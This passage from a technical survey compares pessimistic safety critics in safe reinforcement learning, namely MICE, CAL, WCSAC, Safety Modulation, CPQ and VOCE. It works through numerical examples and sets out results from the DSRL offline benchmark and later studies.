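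The factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates, also shrinks β regardless of the bias. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.007 by the 500th update, so the formula would almost remove the extra cost even if the critic still underestimated. Gao and colleagues include this factor to prove that the critic converges to the true values. Their proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

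The memory has a similar weakness because it holds only unsafe states from the previous policy. If the robot avoids a hazard for a while, the hazard may drop out of the memory. The critic could then forget it, although preventing such forgetting is one of the claimed benefits of MICE.

MICE uses the extra cost in the constraint on each policy update, in versions built on CPO and on PID control. A uniform overestimate cancels in CSC's cost advantage. MICE adds the extra cost to the advantage itself, so it does not cancel and works like a stricter limit. Gao and colleagues derive this bound on the new policy's cost:

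J_C(new) ≤ limit − I + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

I is the discounted sum of the extra costs that the new policy would incur. The last term comes from CSC's Theorem 1, and with their settings it is again about 1,400 · ε_C. If ε_C is 0.02, the term is 28, which exceeds their cost limit of 25. As β approaches 0, so does I, which leaves the bound for CPO.

### What MICE achieved

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In four, a point robot or a car drives to goals or around a circle, and in the other four a robot runs under a speed limit. They trained each method for ten million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

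The version of MICE with PID control stayed within the cost limit better than the ordinary PID Lagrangian method, usually with a similar or higher return. The ordinary method had a higher return on two running tasks, but it exceeded the cost limit on both. MICE kept the average cost below 25 throughout training on the running tasks, though the robot could still have broken the speed limit on some steps. The paper presents these results as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

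The critic in MICE had a bias close to zero, while the critics in the other methods had a large negative bias. The extra cost therefore made the critic more accurate as well as more pessimistic.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the learned extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the return. The constant 5 also led to more violations than 3, so a higher estimate is not always safer, though the difference could be partly chance. A constant makes every state look worse by the same amount, so it doesn't help the robot choose which way to move. If the constant entered the target at every step, as c_I does, even 3 would add up to 300 over a long episode with γ = 0.99, and every policy would appear far above the limit of 25.

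A simpler correction is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues tried this with PID control on two navigation tasks. It reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the two networks making similar errors.

The earlier example with two equally risky actions shows why similar errors matter. Each action had a true risk of 0.10, the estimates were off by 0.05 in either direction, and the agent chose the action with the lower estimate:

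| Critics used for each action | Average estimate for the chosen action |
|---|---|
| One critic | 0.075 |
| Higher of two, errors always the same | 0.075 |
| Higher of two, errors the same half the time | 0.089 |
| Higher of two, errors independent | 0.106 |
| Highest of four, errors independent | 0.138 |

Two independent critics almost remove the bias, but four overcorrect it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four estimates to screen actions and describes this as a heuristic. The amount of pessimism this adds depends on how independent the critics' errors are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

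### An upper confidence bound in the Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues built an algorithm called CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), which also trains several critics but lets the designer choose the amount of pessimism. It replaces the cost estimate in the Lagrangian with an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the critics' estimates + k · (their standard deviation)

Suppose four critics estimate the risk of a lunge at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.094. The bound is the mean plus k standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the value for most of the paper's tasks, it is about 0.20. With k = 2 it is about 0.34, higher than any of the four estimates.

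As with other ensembles, the risk added to the estimate should shrink as the robot gathers experience. The bound may still fall below the true cost, because the critics learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights, so they may all underestimate it.

CAL applies the bound only when it updates the policy and the multiplier. Each critic's Bellman target uses that critic's own estimate for the next step, without the added risk. As a result, the pessimism does not build up from step to step as it can in CSC.

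The second ingredient is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual objective. Writing C for the average of Q_UCB, d for the cost limit and ρ for the strength of the new penalty, the policy update maximises:

E[Q] − λ · (C − d) − (ρ/2) · (C − d)²

If the estimated cost C is below the limit d by at least λ/ρ, the update maximises reward alone. Otherwise, the squared term has the same effect as replacing λ with λ + ρ · (C − d). With λ = 5, ρ = 10 and d = 10, the effective multiplier is 7 if C is 10.2 and 3 if C is 9.8. This resembles the proportional term in PID control, but it uses the critic's estimate rather than the measured cost.

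Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough ρ, the policy and the multiplier λ settle near a locally optimal policy. The proof treats learning as continuous in time, as Stooke and colleagues' analysis of PID control does. Wu and colleagues expect the steadier policy to collect more data near that solution, which should make the critics agree more closely and bring the bound down towards the true cost. Their measurements on two tasks match these expectations.

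### Results for CAL

The main comparison covered nine simulated tasks, with six seeds each. CAL reached higher rewards with fewer violations than three other algorithms that learn from replay buffers. Its rewards were also about as high as those of the best methods that learn only from fresh episodes, after 100,000 to 500,000 training steps instead of their five million. None of those methods met the cost limit on every task. Needing fewer steps also makes training safer for a physical robot, since it could fail at any step.

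CAL usually made 20 training updates for each step in the environment, more than the other algorithms with replay buffers. Wu and colleagues tested on two tasks whether this explained the difference. Giving the other methods more updates raised their rewards but did not help them stay within the limit.

CAL was also tested with the pessimism removed (k = 0) and everything else unchanged, the kind of test that is missing for CSC. Without the pessimism, CAL had significantly more violations on the three tasks tested, and on two of them it never learned a policy that met the limit. A large k reduced costs further but could also lower the reward.

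Pessimism could not replace the squared penalty. Without the penalty (ρ = 0), costs oscillated severely. Even with k = 2, using the upper bound alone led to far more violations than using the full algorithm with k = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where an algorithm bids on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The algorithm had to maximise what the advertisers paid while meeting each one's target for return on investment. It could update its policy only once a week, so an unsafe policy would stay in use for days. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method (226 against 96, in scaled units) and missed the targets slightly less often (17.3% against 19.5%). In the first two weeks, another method missed them slightly less often than CAL. The test shows that the approach can work outside simulation, but the violations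 were missed financial targets, which are very different from a robot falling.

Later results cast doubt on how much the ensemble of critics matters. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) presents a method that, like CAL, uses an augmented Lagrangian, but averages its critics without adding an uncertainty margin. With the same ensemble, it outperformed CAL on every task in the study, and it learned stable, safe behaviour even with a single critic. A more accurate estimate and a steadier update may therefore provide some of the benefit that pessimism is meant to provide in CAL.

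### Pessimism about rare bad outcomes

An action can have a low average cost and still occasionally be disastrous. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), a 2021 algorithm, limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. Its critic estimates both the mean and the variance of the future cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve. If q is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, the tail average is:

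mean + ( φ(Φ⁻¹(q)) / q ) · (standard deviation)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. *GIN* (2022), which applies the method to self-driving cars, prints the formula without the inverse. For q = 0.1, this would almost double the margin.

The correct margin is about 1.76 standard deviations for q = 0.1 and 0.20 for q = 0.9. Wu and colleagues used q = 0.1 and found that WCSAC performed worse than CAL. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used q = 0.9 and reported that this almost neutral setting gave the best reward and cost. The choice of q may therefore explain some of WCSAC's worse performance against CAL. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that WCSAC's learned variance is less stable than the disagreement among several critics.

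When failure is all-or-nothing, the tail average adds no information beyond the failure rate. If a robot falls in 3% of episodes, the worst 10% of episodes include every fall, so their average cost is 0.30. Requiring that average to be at most 0.03 limits falls to 0.3% of episodes. In CSC's setting, the designer could choose a smaller χ to get the same effect.

The worst episodes matter more when costs accumulate. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran trained policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on three navigation tasks. The cost limit was 25, and the ten worst episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. On one task, CPO averaged 19 over all episodes, within the limit, but 139 over the worst ten.

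They then tried stronger constraints, including a critic that predicts the whole distribution of costs for each action and penalises its upper tail. On a navigation task with many hazards, every approach failed. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. One explanation they suggest is that the robot has to pass close to hazards to do the task, so penalising danger also discourages useful behaviour.

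On two running tasks, methods with a critic of tail costs could bring the tail within the limit without destroying the return, but so could ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter internal limit. A stricter limit might also be enough to match MICE's results on running tasks, since MICE's extra cost tightens the limit too. Gao and colleagues did not report a PID run with a lower limit, which would have tested this.

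WCSAC also uses its critic to adjust the multiplier. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that the penalty stays too weak if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, so the paper's method bases the penalty on the agent's actual performance instead. The objection also applies to CAL, because CAL compares Q_UCB with the limit when it updates λ.

Penalising bad outcomes can also discourage exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends WCSAC with a separate data-collection policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, object that this does not keep costs within the limit during data collection. Their algorithm, COX-Q, reduces the exploratory change to an action if the estimated cost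 would otherwise exceed the cost limit. It also discards its critics' lowest cost predictions to counter underestimation. They acknowledge that this restriction on exploration assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control costs effectively early in training, when data are scarce.

### The case against overestimation

*Safety Modulation* trains its critic to avoid overestimating risk. The critic minimises:

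(Q_C(s, a) − y)² + 0.1 · Q_C(s, a)²

The second term pulls every estimate towards 0. If the estimates were stored in a table, each would equal its target divided by 1.1, about 9% too low. Each reduced estimate is then used to compute the next target, so the error accumulates, much as if γ were 0.90 instead of 0.99. If a robot incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step of a very long episode, the true discounted cost is 10, but the estimate would settle at about 0.9.

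The reason for avoiding overestimates lies in how the algorithm uses them. It adds the critic's estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode and multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total. With a limit of 25, the weight is almost 1 for a total of 20, about 0.67 for 24, 0 for 25 and −8 for 27. If the correct total is 24, overestimating it by 3 turns a slightly reduced reward into a severe penalty. The algorithm therefore also caps the critic's estimate at the cost limit. (The weighting assumes positive rewards, since a negative weight would turn a negative reward into a bonus.)

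*Safety Modulation* also doubles the cost limit at the start of training and lowers it to its intended value over the first 1.5 million of ten million steps. This is meant to keep an inaccurate critic from penalising the agent too heavily before it has learned the task. The choice is reasonable in a simulator, but it allows more unsafe events early in training, when CSC is most cautious.

On six navigation tasks, with three runs each, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. CPO sometimes earned more but far exceeded the limit. Without the term that shrinks the estimates, the agent's results varied more and it earned less for much of training on the two tasks tested, though its final reward on one of them was similar.

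These results do not contradict the finding that ordinary critics' estimates are too low, because *Safety Modulation* does not compare its critic's estimates with true costs. The extra term may help by making training more stable, whichever way the critic errs. The method can also tolerate low estimates better than CSC can, because it keeps an exact count of the costs already incurred and so still applies the penalty as the robot approaches the limit. An all-or-nothing failure, such as a fall, has no running total, so the robot gets no warning if the critic underestimates the risk.

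### Where each method adds risk

| Method | What it makes look more dangerous | When the added risk fades | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Actions more common under the policy than in the buffer | When the policy and the buffer agree | Rare failures of familiar actions |
| CAL | Actions on which the critics disagree | As the critics come to agree | Errors that all the critics share |
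| MICE | States similar to recently recorded unsafe ones | As the weight β shrinks | Hazards the agent has not yet met |
| WCSAC | Actions whose costs vary widely | When outcomes become more predictable | Bad outcomes missing from the data |

The methods differ most before the robot's first fall. At that point, MICE's memory is empty, WCSAC has no variation in cost to learn from, and CAL's critics may all output values near 0. Only CSC's penalty is designed to raise estimates without any recorded cost. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, which would give MICE some unsafe examples from the start.

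CSC's approach looks less attractive once the robot has fallen several times. Suppose the robot has often fallen on gravel and has never tried a slow turn on flat ground. If its policy starts choosing the turn more often, CSC raises the estimated risk of turning, even without evidence that turning is dangerous. MICE adds cost near the gravel and almost none on flat ground. CAL may add some risk to the turn, but this added risk should shrink after a few attempts. WCSAC would keep treating the gravel as dangerous however much data it had, as long as the outcomes there remained unpredictable.

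CAL and MICE also have no filter that rejects individual actions. In the earlier example, where the critic wrongly rated a safe shortcut as dangerous, either method would make the robot less likely to take the shortcut, but it could still do so occasionally and collect the data that correct the mistake. However, it would also take some actions that really are dangerous.

None of the experiments on CAL, MICE or *Safety Modulation* included CSC, so they do not show where pessimism prevents the most failures. A method can also apply pessimism in more than one place. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which learns from fixed data, raises cost estimates both for actions known to be unsafe and for those the data do not support.

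## Pessimistic safety critics trained from fixed data

Kumar and colleagues designed CQL for agents that learn from fixed data and cannot test a doubtful action. Safety critics trained from fixed data have the same limitation. Suppose the records contain almost no lunges, and the critic estimates the risk of lunging at 0.01 when it is really 0.30. A robot learning live would fall after about three lunges on average, and the fall would raise the estimate. Nothing in the fixed data contradicts the estimate, so each policy update may make lunging more likely. The error appears only after deployment, when a robot that lunges once per episode falls in about 30% of episodes.

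Excess caution does less harm with fixed data than in live training, where wrongly vetoing an action also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct the mistake. An offline agent collects no data anyway, so excess caution only lowers its return. The agent also can't fall during training, whatever its critic estimates.

*COptiDICE* (2022) constrains an upper bound on a policy's cost instead of the estimated cost, because estimates made from data that other policies collected always contain some error.

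### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

CSC's penalty works poorly on fixed data that mix safe and unsafe behaviour, because once the policy favours careful steps, the penalty can make the critic rate a lunge as safer than a careful step. In live training this distortion fades as the buffer fills with careful steps, but no new steps are added to a fixed dataset.

In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) make a similar objection to copying CQL's penalty for costs. They argue that raising the cost estimates for all the policy's actions does harm when those actions are well represented in the data. Their algorithm, CPQ, raises the estimates only for actions that look unfamiliar.

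To find those actions, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses each recorded action, given its state, into a short code, then reconstructs the action from the code. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ then samples several actions from the policy, encodes them, and measures the KL divergence between each code's distribution and the standard normal. It flags an action if the divergence is at least a threshold d. For a code with one dimension and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the square of its mean. With d = 2, CPQ would flag an action whose code has a mean of 3 (divergence 4.5) but not one whose code has a mean of 1 (divergence 0.5).

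The cost critic then minimises:

E[ (Q_C(s, a) − y)² ] − α · E[ Q_C(s, flagged action) ]

The second term raises the estimates for flagged actions. If the algorithm flags none of the sampled actions, only the ordinary Bellman error remains. CPQ adjusts α automatically, and α stops growing once the flagged actions' estimates exceed 1.5 times the cost limit. With a limit of 30, a flagged action would be estimated at about 45, whatever its true cost.

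CPQ does not subtract this cost estimate from the reward. Xu and colleagues tried that in preliminary experiments, but it did not work well because the raised estimates had spread to familiar actions near the boundary of the data. They call the resulting critic "distorted". CSC subtracts its own pessimistic estimates from the reward, though Xu and colleagues tested a different penalty and give no figures for their failed attempt.

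CPQ instead uses the cost critic as a gate on the reward critic, whose target becomes:

reward + γ · E[ Q_R(s′, a′) if Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ limit, otherwise 0 ]

Here Q_R is the estimated return. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for a step, and its next action has an estimated return of 50. With γ = 0.99, the target for the step is 50.5 if the next action passes the gate and 1 if it does not. A blocked action therefore also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. The policy update applies the same gate and maximises the estimated return, counting blocked actions as 0.

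A value of 0 is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume in their analysis. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, a blocked action would score higher than a permitted one. The gate also gives the policy no guidance in states where the critic blocks every action, because all the actions score 0.

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions above the limit. The proof assumes that the critic is a table and that each of these actions appears at least occasionally in the data. It also ignores sampling error from a limited dataset, so it does not protect against a familiar action that looks safe because the data happen to contain few of its failures.

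### How CPQ performed in its original tests

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward.

The main baselines for CPQ were Lagrangian versions of two offline algorithms. BCQ-Lag builds on BCQ, which samples actions from a model of the data, adjusts them slightly and chooses among the results. BEAR-Lag builds on BEAR, which penalises the policy for diverging from the data. CPQ earned more reward than both and stayed within the cost limit.

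In BEAR-Lag, one multiplier enforces the cost limit and another keeps the policy close to the data. Xu and colleagues report that the two multipliers rose in turn until the penalties outweighed the reward. Staying close to the data can conflict with meeting the cost limit because the policy also copies the unsafe half of the data. Training on the safe half alone would remove the conflict but discard the actions that earned the most reward.

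CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector flagging some actions that the data did support, which made the cost estimates for those actions far too high. The main comparison omits a version of CPQ with ordinary cost estimates, so it does not show how much of the safety came from pessimism about unfamiliar actions.

### VOCE

*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises the cost estimates for actions outside the data and lowers their estimated return by applying CQL's penalty to the reward critic. The cost penalty has no term that lowers the estimates for recorded actions. In a table, with a large enough weight, it gives an upper bound on the cost of every action it covers, after allowing for sampling error, whereas CSC's penalty bounds only the average cost over the policy's actions.

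VOCE also has no gate. It computes an improved distribution over actions:

new probability ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (Q_R − λ · Q_C) / η )

The multiplier λ enforces the cost limit, and η controls how far the distribution may move from the current policy. The algorithm then trains the policy network to imitate this distribution.

Suppose the policy picks two actions equally often. The familiar one has an estimated return of 10 and a cost of 20. The unfamiliar one has an estimated return of 12 and a true cost of 25, which the critic overestimates as 45. With λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the unfamiliar action would have a probability of 82% under its true cost, but the overestimate lowers this to 38%. With a cost limit of 30, CPQ would block it completely. Guan and colleagues object that CPQ in effect ends an episode wherever the cost estimate passes the limit, which makes high-reward policies hard to find. They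 did not include CPQ in their experiments, so they did not test this objection.

The experiments compared VOCE with BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE and another Lagrangian method on four navigation tasks, with three random seeds. In the datasets, 80%, 60% or 40% of the episodes met the cost limit. VOCE earned the highest rewards, and it stayed within the cost limit with every dataset on the two tasks that involved driving to a goal. It exceeded the limit on the two button-pressing tasks when safe episodes were scarce, but its costs were still lower than the other methods'.

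Guan and colleagues also ran VOCE without pessimism about cost. Rewards stayed the same or rose, but costs exceeded the limit on some tasks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not run this comparison for CSC. Its results support deliberate overestimation more directly than CPQ's do. Removing the pessimism about reward lowered returns considerably.

VOCE's rewards peaked when 70% to 90% of the episodes in its dataset met the cost limit. A higher share of safe episodes could even raise costs. One likely reason is that the critic needs some high-cost examples to learn which actions to avoid.

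Guan, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *POCE*, extend the approach to problems that limit the cost in individual states as well as the total.

### The DSRL benchmark

CPQ's early success did not carry over to a larger set of tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) released DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one of the tasks come from SafetyGymnasium (navigation and running), eight from BulletSafetyGym (similar tasks with shorter episodes) and nine from MetaDrive (driving).

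They trained each method for three cost limits, with three seeds per limit. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. The benchmark divides the measured cost by the limit, so a value of 1 or less counts as safe. It rescales the return so that 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 is the highest.

For each method, the table counts the tasks where average cost was within the limit, then the tasks where the method also had a return of at least 0.2. The last three columns give average return and cost. BC-Safe, the simplest method, has no critic and copies the actions in episodes that met the limit.

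| Method | Within the limit, of 38 | Also with return of at least 0.2 | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 20 | 6 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 6 | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 2 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | at least 17 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

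CPQ met the limit more often than either Lagrangian method, but its return was 0.04 or less on 14 of the 20 tasks where it was safe. Nine of those 14 were the driving tasks, where its return was lower than the worst recorded return. BCQ-Lag did slightly better than CPQ at being both safe and useful, and simple copying did much better than both.

CPQ was also far from safe on some tasks. Its cost was about 10 to 12 times the limit when a simulated car had to press buttons among hazards. CPQ is pessimistic only about unfamiliar actions, so it doesn't correct the critic for underestimating the cost of a familiar one.

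These averages can hide violations at individual limits. Suppose a driving policy has a cost of 18 when the limit is 10, 14 when it is 20 and 16 when it is 40. The ratios of cost to limit average 0.97, so the benchmark counts the method as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 80%.

### Why critics fail on fixed data

Liu and colleagues blame errors in the cost critics, which they say make policies too risky when the critics underestimate costs and too cautious when they overestimate them. CPQ's results show both patterns, which fits this explanation. But the study does not test it directly by comparing the critics' estimates with true costs, a comparison Gao and colleagues made for live training.

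The Lagrangian methods depend on accurate estimates even more offline than in live training. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use PID control, but offline the controller can respond only to the critic's estimate, so no measured cost can correct a penalty that is too low or too high. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason such methods end up either unsafe or too cautious.

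Long episodes seem to make matters worse. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both have a task in which a car drives in a circle, with almost identical rules. In BulletSafetyGym, where episodes are shorter, CPQ earned a return of 0.71 at a third of the allowed cost. In the easier of the two SafetyGymnasium versions, it earned 0.02 at 2.3 times the allowed cost, although the limits there were twice as high. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer episodes and shorter time steps are responsible. Bellman updates have to carry costs back through more steps in a long episode, so errors can build up more.

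The amount and accuracy of the data also matter. With fewer recorded episodes, most methods' costs rose, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were among the most sensitive. Liu and colleagues also relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as having low cost and high reward, to imitate lucky runs. CPQ's reward dropped sharply in SafetyGymnasium and its cost rose. The false records made dangerous actions look familiar and safe, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions could not help.

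The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which has no cost critic, had the best balance between return and cost. It predicts the next action from recent history, a target return and a target cost. Its average cost was slightly above the limit in SafetyGymnasium (1.06) and BulletSafetyGym (1.04) and below it in MetaDrive (0.80). Its returns were higher than those of BC-Safe in all three.

### Newer results on the same tasks

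DSRL remains a common test. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps DSRL's three limits per task. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 38 DSRL tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested their own method, QPT, and eight others with a single limit of 10. One of the eight, FISOR, maximises reward inside the region it classifies as safe and minimises risk outside it.

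| Method | Within the limit, of 38 | Also with return of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QPT | 38 | 31 |
| BC-Safe | 37 | 28 |
| FISOR | 33 | 23 |
| CPQ | 27 | 12 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 8 |

The ranking of CPQ and BCQ-Lag is clearer here than in the earlier benchmark, but the figures probably overstate every method's performance. Hu and colleagues tried several configurations and reported the one with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit in evaluation. On 13 tasks, QPT's cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 of the limit, so some of these policies might exceed it in new episodes. The CPQ and BCQ-Lag results on the four button tasks are identical to the averages that Liu and colleagues published for higher limits, so those rows do not compare the methods under the same limit.

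QPT combines a model like CDT with critics for reward and cost. Its cost critic trains two networks and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman target, which tends to underestimate costs, so the critic is not pessimistic. Xu and colleagues avoided using this technique for costs for that reason. Even so, penalising the policy with QPT's cost critic made the policy safer. On one driving task, the penalty cut the cost from 0.94 to 0.14 of the limit without reducing the return. On a hopping task, it cut the cost from 0.65 to 0.22, but the return fell from 0.54 to 0.15.

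QPT also trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, which may keep it away from the actions whose costs the critic is most likely to underestimate. BC-Safe's results also suggest that, with enough safe episodes to copy, staying close to the data can prevent more violations than a pessimistic critic does. Neither benchmark includes VOCE or CSC, so the comparison covers only some kinds of pessimism.

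### From fixed data to live exploration

Offline benchmarks measure the safety cost of a finished policy, but not how many failures a pessimistic critic would prevent during training, because the agent never acts while it learns. The recorded episodes came from agents that other algorithms had trained live in simulators, and the offline critics learn from the costs those agents incurred. For a physical robot, someone would have to accept the damage from such failures or find existing records of them.

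Choosing a configuration by its evaluated cost, as Hu and colleagues did, also requires live trials. If a designer tests ten configurations for 20 episodes each and half of them fail in 10% of their episodes, the search alone causes about ten failures.

Some offline errors would matter less in live training. If a car exceeded its cost limit tenfold, data from a few episodes would raise the critic's cost estimates. CPQ's poor results on the button tasks therefore do not imply that a live version would stay as unsafe, although it would have to incur some of those costs to improve.

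Other errors would matter more if a live agent used CPQ's detector to veto actions. A false alarm could then become permanent, like the wrongly rejected shortcut. An exploring robot also reaches states missing from its data. Xu and colleagues leave such states out of their analysis because they train only on recorded ones.

Offline training can still help an agent that will later act in its environment, because the critic can learn from recorded failures before the agent starts. In CSC's car-navigation test, 1,000 labelled transitions reduced failures for all the methods. Liu and colleagues list safe adaptation after offline training as an open problem, and their benchmark does not test it.

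The benchmark's safety standard may also be too weak for a physical system, live or offline, because it averages cost over episodes. Bloor and colleagues, writing about chemical plants and other industrial processes, note that meeting a constraint on average is typically not enough for most engineering systems.
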